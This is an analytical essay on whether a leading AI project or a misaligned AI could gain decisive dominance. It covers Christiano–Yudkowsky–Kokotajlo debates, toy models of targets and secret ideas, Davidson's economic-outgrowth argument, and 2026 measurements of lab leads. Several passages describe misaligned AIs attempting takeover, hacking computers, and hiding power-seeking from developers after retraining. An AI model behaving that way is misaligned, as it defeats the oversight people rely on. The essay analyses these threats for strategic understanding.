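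The third step is the most doubtful because targets that weaker systems have won are out of the leader's reach only if the winners can keep them. When a software company repairs a flaw, the flaw is gone for every attacker. But when a weak AI hijacks a computer, a stronger AI may be able to hijack it again, and the weak AI may even have made this easier. If it controls a million computers through one set of passwords, the leader needs to steal only the passwords. Similarly, if a company has made a fortune with AI, a thief can take the fortune.

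The fourth step does not mean that people are safe, either. In his 2022 essay, Christiano predicts that by the time an AI could overpower humanity with nanotechnology, earlier systems will either have radically advanced human research or have killed people "in more boring ways".

### How much is left for the leader

How much the leader loses depends on the clearance rate, which is the share of reachable targets that others have won or defended before the leader arrives. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 targets are spread evenly in difficulty from 0 to 100. The best previous system can reach every target up to 60, and the leader's can reach every target up to 65. The leader would find 65 targets if nobody had acted before it. Otherwise it finds the 5 that only it can reach, plus whatever the weaker systems and their owners have left of the other 60.

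| Share of reachable targets cleared | Left below 60 | Between 60 and 65 | Total for the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 5 | 65 |
| 30% | 42 | 5 | 47 |
| 50% | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| 90% | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| 100% | 0 | 5 | 5 |

At a clearance rate of 90%, the leader finds about a sixth of the targets it would have found in an unprepared world, compared with nearly three quarters at 30%. Doubling the leader's margin, so that it reached 70 targets instead of 65, would give it 5 more, while a fall in the clearance rate from 90% to 80% would give it 6. So we can infer rather little from the existence of a near-peer until we know what people have done with it.

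The share of targets cleared also depends on how much time passes. If owners and defenders clear a fifth of the remaining targets every month, 59% are gone after four months and 93% after a year. This creates some tension within Christiano's views. He expects it to take years rather than decades to get from AI with a large impact to an unrecognisable world, and sees "a real chance that it's months". If it takes only months, weaker systems will have had little time to clear targets, unless they also speed up the clearing.

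The example treats all targets as equally valuable, which favours the easy-targets argument. If each target above 60 were worth ten times as much as one below 60, the leader would collect 56 units of value at a clearance rate of 90%, against 110 in an unprepared world. It would lose about half of the value, rather than the five sixths it loses when all targets are worth the same. Yudkowsky's position, in the terms of the example, is that a single target above 60 could be enough for control of the world, in which case the clearance rate below 60 would hardly matter.

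### Markets, software, armies and persuasion

The argument is most convincing for markets. A company that can serve customers profitably has good reason to do so, can usually do it legally, and becomes harder to displace as it grows. Christiano says of AI research that the leading projects have "picked the low hanging fruit", so a new idea rarely gives one of them a giant win. The same should be true of companies that sell AI, and in each of its industries UberTool would have to compete with established firms that have good tools of their own.

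Even in markets, though, easy opportunities can take a long time to disappear. Christiano estimated that in 2021 Nvidia, which designs the chips that most AI developers use, was selling them for about ten times what they cost. When Yudkowsky asked how this could last, Christiano explained that Nvidia had not historically sold enough chips for its lead to be worth much. He predicted that competitors would now reduce the markup. He had made a similar bet the year before by investing in other chip companies instead of Nvidia, and lost. He also admitted that he had been wrong to expect Google to compete harder. If a firm can keep such a large advantage when rich competitors can see it, an AI developer might find other profitable opportunities that nobody has taken. Some may be simple. Travellers carried heavy suitcases for decades before wheeled ones became common, even though wheels were not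 new.

Software flaws resemble the invented example most closely. A defender with last year's AI can search its own code for every flaw that AI would find, and the leader can't exploit the ones it repairs. Attack and defence use nearly the same skill, unlike with most other targets. Whether defenders actually keep up is an empirical question, and the record of software flaws provides some evidence.

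The argument fits military advantage less well, because armies don't use up a limited supply of easy victories. AI systems nearly as strong as the leader's matter here mainly because they help other armies prepare. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that an AGI able to simulate very complex situations could in principle find the easiest route through an enemy's prepared defences, but that this route would still be "far from free". Better planning reduces an attacker's losses of soldiers and equipment but doesn't eliminate them. The paper leaves open the possibility that an AGI's speed could be decisive even if its intelligence were not.

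Armies also take time to turn AI into equipment. Christiano estimates that less than a year separates a world where AI only does research from one with "killer robots everywhere". A four-month lead would cover at least a third of that time. During the transition, the leader could therefore have far more working robots than a follower with nearly the same AI in its laboratories.

Whether weaker AI systems would use up the easy opportunities for persuasion depends on what the persuader wants. In his debate with Christiano, years before OpenAI released a model called GPT-5, Yudkowsky imagined a system of that name. In his scenario, copies outside OpenAI's control persuade hundreds of millions of susceptible people to give away much of their income, and many governments fail to stop them. He did not expect this to happen. If it did, a later and more persuasive AI would find those people poorer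 and perhaps warier. But it could still win over the same voters at the next election. Weaker systems could therefore take most of the money available to a persuader and leave most of the political influence for the leader, unless they also taught people and institutions to resist.

### Targets that weaker systems leave behind

Most near-peer systems belong to companies and governments that will not rob banks or blackmail officials, so only defenders will clear the targets that are illegal to take. Suppose that half of the targets in the example are illegal at every level of difficulty, and that below difficulty 60, others clear 90% of the legal targets while defenders clear only 30% of the illegal ones. A leader that obeys the law then finds 5 or 6 targets, while one that does not, such as a misaligned AI or a group of criminals with a stolen system, finds 29. The easy-targets argument is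 therefore more reassuring about an ambitious company that stays within the law than about a misaligned AI.

Some targets are all or nothing, so a system that does 95% of what they require gets none of the reward. Yudkowsky's example is protein structure. The first AlphaFold came close to being good enough to replace other ways of finding a protein's shape, but it left nearly all of this target to AlphaFold 2, which was good enough to start replacing them. Christiano said he had no idea what AlphaFold 2 was good for and guessed that its value was fairly small. His general reply is that large prizes attract many attempts, so somebody usually collects part of the value early. This seems right for products that are useful when imperfect, such as coding assistants. It doesn't help with a task like disarming an opponent, where an attacker that destroys 95% of the opponent's weapons may still have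 lost.

People also leave known weaknesses unfixed. Yudkowsky complained in 2021 that rich countries had stopped hurrying to build vaccine factories once they had enough doses for themselves, although the benefits of building more were obvious. Christiano has similar doubts about people. In 2019 he gave even odds that humanity would rise to the challenge of a new problem with very high stakes, and Covid-19 lowered his estimate. Yet his argument requires millions of separate owners to act on what their AI finds. If a hospital's AI reports a flaw but nobody has had time to install the repair, the hospital is still an easy target. The argument depends on how many targets people have secured, which can be far fewer than their AI systems could secure.

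Other resources are out of reach for weaker systems. In the interview, Christiano says that if one country were ten years ahead in technology, everyone would expect it to expand into space first and to claim more of what is there in the very long run. Nothing weaker AI does on Earth would use up that opportunity. But expanding into space would not quickly give the leader control of the world, and if its lead were only four months, other countries would soon follow.

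Finally, progress may be gradual for years and then speed up suddenly. A commenter on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* expects predictable improvement up to systems that can do research on their own, then a jump to superintelligence unless somebody interrupts it. The commenter thinks it may be hard to stop at a system that can do research but is not yet much more competent than humans. In the example, the previous system would reach 60 targets and the leader would soon reach 95. Even a perfect clearance rate would then leave the leader 35 targets that everybody else would find hard to defend.

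### Early attempts by weaker AIs

A related claim concerns AI systems that seek power for themselves. If weaker versions exist before the leader's, some of them should try to take over too early, because a system that waits may lose its chance to a rival or a successor. These attempts should fail and warn people, who would tighten security and perhaps slow development. A stronger misaligned AI would then face defenders who had already beaten a few cruder attempts.

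People are more likely to get a warning if the AI systems differ from one another. Suppose there are ten power-seeking systems, each with a 20% chance of acting early, and that 90% of early attempts fail in public. If the systems decide independently, there is an 86% chance of at least one public failure. If they are copies of the same model and all make the same decision, the chance is only about 20%. People would therefore get more warning from several developers' rival models than from a million copies of one developer's model.

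The warnings would also carry a risk, because with ten independent systems there is an 18% chance that at least one attempt succeeds or goes unnoticed. The claim depends on early attempts being both clumsy enough to fail and serious enough to alarm people, and a given attempt might be only one of these.

An AI that understands its own weakness may decide not to attempt a takeover. Yudkowsky expects the early signs of danger to be less obvious than a failed takeover and easy to misread. A system that partly understood its situation would start to avoid actions its operators consider bad, and he thinks they would most likely be pleased with it. If they did recognise the danger, they might stop and try to correct the system, but he expects that they would fail and that somebody else would carry on.

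He also doubts that smaller versions of a disaster necessarily come first. Nobody had to fly a small plane into a building and kill 100 people before the attacks of September 11, 2001, which killed about 3,000. If somebody had, he argues, the world's response would not have been proportionate to its response to the real attacks. A failed takeover by a weak AI could look like an ordinary crime or a software fault, and people might only repair one flaw and retrain one model.

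Retraining could make matters worse. If developers remove each behaviour that revealed an AI was seeking power, the AI may stop seeking power, or it may just hide it better. Christiano thinks researchers can study this kind of deception experimentally before the stakes become critical. But he agrees with Yudkowsky that there may be no "fire alarm", and that developers can probably build valuable products without solving the alignment problem. Early failures would help most if the developers who saw them had another reason to stop and investigate the causes.

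## The case that gradual progress can still end in one actor's dominance

In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that even if AI progress is gradual, there is at least a 30% chance that one AI project, or one AI, would be able to take over the world. He was responding to Christiano's view that the leader will be one participant in a "soup" of powerful systems, from which many people conclude that no single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage. Kokotajlo accepted that progress would be gradual, but he had also heard Christiano say that the future would be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". He worried that the leading project's AI might be misaligned and take over by itself. He did not predict that a human group would take over, and thought a project that controlled its AI might instead help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI projects.

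### What a thirty-year lead used to be worth

The argument starts from the history of war, where Kokotajlo compares the strength of opposing sides using Elo, the chess rating system. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about 90% of the time. He guesses that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points above Poland, and that the Axis powers in 1941 were about 300 points below the rest of the world combined, which gives them a 15% chance of winning by the standard formula.

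He also thinks that if all of 1939 Germany had appeared in the world of 1910, it would have been about 400 points above everyone else put together. He claims that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the entire world of 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and a single warship of a new type could often defeat a whole fleet of the old one. A fighter plane could shoot down planes 30 years older until it ran out of ammunition. No state conquered the world in this period, which he attributes to several great powers having similar technology and keeping one another in check.

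A reader objected that Germany would have left its suppliers behind. In 1939 Germany had not stored enough fuel and munitions to conquer western Europe, and the industry of 1910 could not have produced the fuel and steel its tanks needed. Kokotajlo answered that Germany would have conquered western Europe before its economy collapsed, or would have reorganised its industry within a year or two. When the reader pressed the point, Kokotajlo conceded that the reader might be right. The reader also cited the American invasion of Afghanistan, where most of the serious weapons dated from a war that had ended in 1989. The United States suffered a political defeat there despite its enormous technological lead.

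The supply problem weakens the German example more than it weakens the conclusion, because an AI developer would stay in the present and could keep buying from its suppliers. But its factories might be no better than its rivals', even if its ideas were years ahead. The Afghan case is harder to dismiss, since it suggests that an army can win nearly every battle without gaining lasting control.

Another reader pointed out that the 30-year figure comes from countries that already made up a sizeable part of the world. A project spending $1 billion a year is about 1/100,000 of the world economy, so it would have to double about 17 times to match the rest. Kokotajlo replied that Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with an even smaller share of the region's people and income, and ruled it three years later.

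If progress is ten times as fast as in the industrial era, a 3-year lead should be worth what a 30-year lead was worth then. If it is 100 times as fast, 0.3 years, or a little under four months, should be enough. A company with a four-month lead would therefore have the equivalent of a 30-year lead only if progress ran at about 90 times the industrial pace. This assumes that everything that matters in war speeds up by the same factor. If research ran 90 times as fast but factories only ten times, the four-month lead would be worth 30 years in designs but about three years in equipment.

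### Secret ideas on top of public ones

People often told Kokotajlo that no project could get so far ahead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. He answered with a simple model in which each project either publishes its discoveries or keeps them secret. A project can use every public discovery as well as its own secret ones, so the project with the most secrets can use the most discoveries.

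Suppose there are 10,000 public ideas, the leader has 300 secret ones, and each of ten rivals has 100 secret ideas that nobody else has found. Together the rivals have 1,000 secret ideas, more than three times as many as the leader. But each rival can use only 10,100 ideas, while the leader can use 10,300. If projects with more ideas find new ones faster, the gap between the leader and each rival will grow.

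The leader still has to keep its secrets and fund its work. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to increase only a little while research sped up enormously, because people would still be working in companies and governments much like today's. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, yet it built its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did. England failed to stop its early industrial technology from leaving the country, but Kokotajlo thought secrets were much harder to keep in a whole economy than in an AI project. DeepMind was then losing something like a billion dollars a year, and its parent company kept funding it.

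In his scenario, the leading AI companies "go quiet" early in the acceleration, backed by huge investments or government funding. The leader starts a year ahead of the next project, but leaks, spying and sales cut the lead to six months. He equates those six months with 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress, which is three times what his own multipliers give. At 10 to 100 times the industrial pace, six months would bring 5 to 50 years of progress, reaching the 30-year mark only if the pace were at least 60 times the industrial one.

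### The retraction

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo withdrew the argument because of a more basic mistake: it confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 300 secret ideas and its rivals find 100 ideas a year. The rivals need three years to reach the leader's current position. If progress becomes ten times as fast, they find 1,000 ideas a year, and the same 300 secrets give the leader a lead of only 0.3 years. It would need 3,000 secret ideas to stay three years ahead.

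Whether the leader can collect secrets that quickly depends on where its new ideas come from. If every project keeps everything secret, the leader's stock of secrets grows in step with the pace of progress, and its lead in time stays the same. Kokotajlo thinks it more realistic that some ideas are public, and considers a leader that finds 10% of its new ideas itself and takes the other 90% from published work. Public research then speeds up both projects. The leader's stock of secrets still grows a little, but its lead in time shrinks because the follower advances much faster.

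The size of the effect follows from his assumption that a project finds new ideas in proportion to the ideas it can already use. If a tenth of the leader's new ideas are its own, its lead in ideas grows a tenth as fast, in percentage terms, as its total stock. When the total stock and the pace of progress both grow tenfold, the lead in ideas grows only by a factor of 10^0.1, or about 1.26. The table applies this to a leader that starts with 300 secret ideas and a three-year lead. The last row gives the lead it would need if a 30-year lead was enough in the industrial era, when the pace of progress is set to one.

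| Share of its new ideas that the leader finds itself | Lead at 10 times the pace | Lead at 100 times the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.38 years | 0.05 years |
| 30% | 0.60 years | 0.12 years |
| 50% | 0.95 years | 0.30 years |
| 100% | 3 years | 3 years |
| Lead needed for dominance | 3 years | 0.3 years |

At 100 times the pace, a leader with a 10% share would be about 17 days ahead but would need a lead of about 110 days. To get that far ahead, it would have to find at least half of its new ideas itself. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a slow takeoff is almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one would have been during the twentieth century.

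He still believed that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough for a decisive strategic advantage, and that leads of this size are reasonably common in technology. He gave up the claim that a leader had a reasonable chance of keeping such a lead for a few years. A leading company could still lengthen its lead by attracting talent and investment, lobbying for rules that keep competitors out, and collecting more data as more people use its products. But these effects would now have to be very strong to outweigh the automatic shrinking of the lead.

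One reader thought Kokotajlo had retracted too much, since one actor could still come to dominate after gradual progress. He replied that the core argument now led to nearly the opposite conclusion, because a decisive strategic advantage becomes less likely as progress becomes more widely distributed. He did not give a new estimate to replace the 30%.

Kokotajlo thought that one corporation would probably have enough if it did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. But in the table, if the corporation's share stayed at 30%, its three-year lead would shrink to 0.12 years at 100 times the pace, and it would have needed to start about seven and a half years ahead. His guess could still be right if the corporation's share rose during the takeoff, for example because its rivals stopped publishing.

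Faster research may also let a company hold more secrets at once. In the comments on the retraction, a reader argued that leaks and spying depend on social habits, which may not speed up as much as technology does. A company that can keep each discovery secret for a year would hold far more secrets if it made ten times as many discoveries in that year. Kokotajlo agreed that this would matter but was unsure whether it would outweigh the automatic shrinking. He still felt comfortable predicting that a decisive strategic advantage was "probably" more likely this time than in the past.

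### Whether ideas or clock time matter

Another reader asked whether the ability to dominate would depend on the lead in ideas rather than in time. "Maybe," Kokotajlo answered, and called his model "a bit janky". He had assumed that dominance depended on the lead in time, but also that the lead needed would shrink as progress sped up. He thought a better model might use ideas directly. He said historical data would strongly support such a model if they showed that the years needed for dominance had fallen in step with the rise in the number of ideas produced each year.

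If leads shorten in exact proportion to the speed-up, measuring them in years or in ideas gives the same result. A 30-year lead when the world produces 100 ideas a year is 3,000 ideas, and so is a 0.3-year lead when it produces 10,000 a year. A leader that needs 3,000 secrets to dominate but has only 300 is therefore 2,700 short at either pace, and speeding everyone up does not by itself supply the rest. The 2019 argument wrongly assumed that the leader would still be three years ahead after the speed-up, which would require it to have found the missing secrets.

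Any such count ignores that some ideas matter more than others. Three hundred discoveries about missile defence could matter more in a war than 3,000 about translation. One commenter distinguished a broad advantage, across many capabilities, from a "tall" one, an overwhelming lead in a single important capability. A leader with few secrets might still achieve a tall advantage if it concentrated its research, though it would then make less progress elsewhere.

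### Selling access without giving away the method

Christiano's objection to the 2019 argument was that companies let others use their technology in exchange for payments, which they can spend on developing more. He argued that a project that refuses to sell will have less income than its competitors, so it will fall behind in computing power and eventually in technology.

Kokotajlo replied that investors and parent companies often support unprofitable projects for years. But in an economy growing as fast as the argument assumes, those backers may quickly become poor compared with everyone else. Suppose the economy and spending on AI both double every year, and a backer can pay for 10% of the world's AI computing power today. If its wealth stays the same, in three years it will be able to pay for just over 1%. Kokotajlo came to accept that this was a serious problem for privately funded projects.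 A government could avoid it by funding a secret project with taxes on the whole economy, so that the project's budget would grow as the economy did.

This narrowed the two men's disagreement, since Christiano accepted that a major state could pull ahead and doubted only that a company could. In a world that spends much of its income on computers, a project with more computing power than all the others combined would have to account for a large fraction of world spending. He thought anything that large would be more like a coalition of states than a project.

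But a company might not have to choose between income and secrecy. Wei Dai, who also commented on the 2019 argument, pointed out that Google earns money from its search engine without revealing the algorithms behind it. An AI developer could likewise sell answers and keep its method secret. The leading American laboratories broadly do this in 2026. They sell access to their models, keep the trained parameters and much of the training method secret, and use some models internally before releasing them or without releasing them. Other developers, including several in China, publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

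Selling access to a model can still help competitors. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), the researcher Tom Davidson notes that customers can train their own models on the outputs they buy. Announcements can also help competitors. When OpenAI presented o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, it published a graph showing that performance rose with the computing power used per answer. Davidson thinks this alone made similar systems much easier to reproduce. He adds that the Chinese company DeepSeek developed its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques.

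A leader can limit such losses by selling only its weaker systems. In the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Kokotajlo expects a company with the only superintelligence to keep its best AI to itself, sell its second-best, and still offer something far better than any competitor does. This would solve Christiano's problem for a leader that is well ahead, but a leader with a close rival is in a weaker position, because customers who can't buy its best system may buy the rival's.

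Kokotajlo now recommends openness instead of secrecy. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, he co-wrote "AI 2040", a plan for delaying superintelligence. In it, the United States and China become extremely open about their AI research so that neither feels it has to race the other.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Davidson considers how a leader might become dominant through economic growth, without attacking anyone. At present, a country can't quickly turn extra output into extra workers. With AGI and capable robots it could, and the new workers would produce more output, which would pay for still more workers, so growth would keep accelerating. In the simplest version, with no trade and no copying, the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy, so a larger country grows faster than a smaller one. If output starts at Y₀ and k is a constant,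 output at time t is Y₀/(1 − kY₀t). This formula eventually gives infinite output, so it can hold only until growth runs into physical limits. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth much.

He illustrates the effect with two countries on the same accelerating path, one with an economy 50% larger than the other's:

1. At 3% annual growth, the smaller country needs 14 years to reach the larger one's present size, so the leader is 14 years ahead.
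2. Both countries speed up, and the leader stays 14 years ahead.
3. Once output doubles every two years, 14 years amount to seven doublings. The leader's economy is then 128 times as large as the follower's and makes up over 99% of their combined output.

The second step treats the countries as two cars without any wind. Kokotajlo gave up that assumption for AI projects, and Davidson also drops it when he discusses the objections.

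One objection is that other countries would outgrow the leader if they traded among themselves. The United States produces about 25% of world output, so the others would form an economy three times as large. A country or trading bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks the leader in AI might reach that share, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would produce over 70% of the total. The precedent is weak, since Britain took four centuries and reached only 8%. A bloc is a more plausible candidate, because the United States and its allies already produce slightly more than half.

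No country makes everything it needs. Without trade, the United States would have to rediscover much of what the Dutch company ASML knows about the machines that make advanced chips. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third of its previous level. A leader that had more than half of world output would still have more than half, and it would recover quickly if its economy soon doubled every few weeks. It could also separate from the world economy gradually, or use the threat of separation to negotiate better terms.

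Davidson's main doubt about whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world is that others would copy its technology. A country at the frontier has to discover new technology, while countries behind it can take apart its robots and phones, hire people who know how they work, or steal the designs. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long periods partly because they could adopt existing technology. The leader's companies would also want to use their AI abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are there. If an American AI helped a German factory build better robots, the robots would be in Germany, and Germany could tax the business. To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid sales that made its own companies richer. Davidson concludes that a country could probably outgrow the world only through a large, well-coordinated effort.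 He thinks this might happen if a small group seized power in the leading country, or if the United States and its allies extended their restrictions on chip exports to keep authoritarian countries behind.

Kokotajlo disagrees about how well copying would work. In the discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, he argues that if technology advances 100 times as fast, engineers taking apart a foreign product will still need months or years to understand it, and it will be obsolete before they finish. He adds that spying would become harder once AI systems had replaced the human staff who knew the secrets. He thinks even a small country could outgrow the rest if it entered the intelligence explosion years, or perhaps only months, before everyone else and nobody attacked or blockaded it.

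Davidson answers that other countries will have AI too and will use it to copy faster. Redesigning a product from an example should be easier than inventing it. Kokotajlo accepts that copying would speed up almost as much as invention if both sides had equally good AI, but he expects that a six-month gap during an intelligence explosion would leave the follower's AI far too slow. Davidson grants that this is plausible but points out that the software explosion must eventually end, after which the follower can get AI about as good as the leader's. If building up robots and factories then takes years, the follower still has time to catch up. They therefore disagree mostly about whether the leader can get most of the world's useful machinery before its advantage in AI runs out.

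The members of a trading bloc might also fear that it would later split. If 51 people out of 100 can band together and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this might refuse to join. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that the risk is smaller for a single country because its government can stop part of the economy from breaking away.

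Even a country that outgrew the rest of the world might lose its lead once its technology reached its limits and others caught up. It could prevent this by claiming resources in space while it was ahead, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If it had 90% of world output and took 90% of the solar system's resources, its temporary lead would become permanent. Davidson doesn't settle whether a country with 60% of output could take much more than 60% of those resources. He also leaves out military force, so a country that had outgrown the world might still be unable to dictate to one with nuclear weapons.

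To outgrow the rest of the world, a company would have to build machines very quickly, before a rival matched its AI. Forethought puts the world's stock of factories, equipment and other productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. If a company had somehow acquired $1 trillion of it and had a nine-month lead, it would have to double its stock every month to reach $512 trillion. With a four-month lead, it would have to double it every two weeks. Davidson estimated that doubling would take about a year just after AGI, which would leave the company with less than $2 trillion after nine months. He later decided to count from the end of the software explosion, when the AI would be much better at designing machines, and he now finds the company's success more plausible but still unlikely. The company would also need the cooperation of firms such as ASML, which could wait a few months and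 make a deal with the rival instead.

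## How long leads last, and whether AI doing AI research lengthens them

Davidson gave his imaginary company a nine-month lead. Most leads that outsiders have measured since 2023 are shorter, and the leads among the top American companies are the shortest.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and has worked out which model scored highest at each point since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it. Another 17 models led between then and June 2026. They led for a median of about seven weeks, and none led for as long as 100 days.

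A company can lead for longer than any of its models, because its newer models often overtake its older ones. OpenAI's o1-mini took the lead in September 2024 and lost it after 96 days to OpenAI's o1, which kept it for another 98, so OpenAI led for more than six months. But Epoch counts a change of leader however small the difference in score. In June 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by 161.3 points to 161.0, a difference much smaller than the uncertainty in either score, so the leader had a near-peer by any definition.

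### Followers several months behind

The gap is wider between these companies and the developers of open-weight models, many of which are Chinese. Epoch tracks this gap with its index, and two government bodies run their own tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares hacking skills. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, a few months later.

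| Measured by | Follower | Behind the leading models by |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | about 6 months overall, 4 on hacking |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 to 7 months on hacking |

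Epoch's estimate of a four-month lag comes from a lenient test. For each day, Epoch takes the best open-weight model so far and finds the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. An open-weight model counts as having caught up with an older leader if it wins in as few as 5% of resampled results. If it had to score higher, the average lag would be six months. The average gap of 8 points supports the longer figure, since the index has been rising by about 15 points a year and would take a little over six months to rise by 8.

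A lag of eight months can mean a large gap in capability, as in CAISI's comparison of DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released a day earlier. CAISI uses a method from school examinations to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty, on a scale where 400 more points of ability means ten times the odds of solving a given task. It gave DeepSeek V4 Pro about 800 points and GPT-5.5 about 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 succeeds about 93% of the time.

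The measured size of a lead depends heavily on the choice of tests. In DeepSeek's published results, its model was level with American models about two months old. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw any results, included some that are not public, and found the model level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. Developers can tune a model to a public test, even unintentionally. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, compares public with private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. That estimate may be somewhat too high, because some private testers run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, which can make the models perform worse.

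The US lead over China looks tiny when it is stated as a percentage difference in benchmark scores. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3% in October 2026, a record low. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash had scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark, against 83.4 for Anthropic's best model. But nobody can convert that percentage into months, and it tends to shrink as both sides approach the maximum score, whether or not the follower is catching up. Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind, while commentators have kept describing China as catching up.

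The lag on hacking is particularly relevant to dominance, and it also depends on the test. On 70 short tasks, AISI found GLM-5.2 about as good as the best models of four months earlier. AISI also tested GLM-5.2 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind, but a real attempt to seize power would look more like the long attack than the short tasks.

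The lag of four to seven months that AISI measured was shorter than the six to ten months its internal tests had shown through most of 2025. However, AISI warned that open-weight models might not repeat the unusually large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April 2026. By October the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, which Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts six to seven months behind on hacking. The two organisations use different tests, so this doesn't prove that the gap widened again, but it gives little reason to think the gap is closing steadily.

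A single impressive release can also make a lead look smaller than it is. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in May 2026 that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the newest American models on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American institutes, reports that it was significantly worse at hacking than the most recent leading models.

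Many customers would not notice the difference between the leading models and those close behind. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the same coding and agentic tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so quickly. A follower can nearly match the leader in the software market while still being well behind in the skills that would matter in a conflict.

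The most recent estimate, from November 2026, suggests a longer lag. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on copying. A leading American company can therefore expect its Chinese rivals to be roughly four to nine months behind and its closest American rival to be weeks behind, if at all.

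### Models that stay inside the company

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test, so they leave out any time a company has a finished model before releasing it. Epoch notes that the leading companies do not always release their best models, whether for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. If the leader releases a model three months after finishing it and its follower releases models as soon as they are finished, a measured lag of four months is really seven.

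For example, in September 2026 OpenAI claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and in October it published 722 mathematical manuscripts. The model behind that claim also wrote the manuscripts, and OpenAI had not released it. Many of the manuscripts included proofs that a computer can check, so mathematicians could examine the model's work even though they couldn't test the model. Google DeepMind also has an unreleased mathematics system, which appears in Epoch's data without a score on the index.

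The size of such a hidden lead is hard to judge. OpenAI has warned that the results without computer-checked proofs could contain errors, and a model that is far ahead in mathematics may be ordinary at hacking or running a factory. If followers also hold models back, the true gap may be no larger than the public one. But a hidden model is more useful to its owner than the ranking suggests, because the owner can use it for AI research while rivals can't buy access to it or copy its answers.

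### How followers catch up

Followers have stayed within months of the leading AI companies with far less computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined.

Followers can catch up by rebuilding what the leader has shown to be possible. A small team of academics came close to reproducing DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 within seven months, although DeepMind had published little about it by then. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Epoch compares this to the four-minute mile, because people try harder once they know that something can be done. But a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release might still need a three-month training run, and the leader would use those months to make further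 progress.

Researchers who change employers bring methods with them, along with knowledge of which experiments failed, so the new employer can avoid repeating them. But researchers move in both directions, and the leading developers pay more. A junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch doubts that staff movement and imitation together could make up for a tenfold gap in computing power.

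It gives more weight to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one. This doesn't take much data. Other models have been trained on about 4 billion tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) from DeepSeek's R1, while MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Epoch guesses, with low confidence, that distillation lets a follower reach broadly similar abilities with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less.

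A distilled model usually performs worse than the model it learned from. R1 scored 79.8% on a set of competition mathematics problems. A distilled model with nearly as many active parameters scored 72.6%, and one with about a twenty-fifth as many scored 28.9%. A developer that wants strong reasoning on many kinds of task also has to train its model by trial and error, which requires equipment and skill of its own. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 was so much weaker at hacking than at other tasks.

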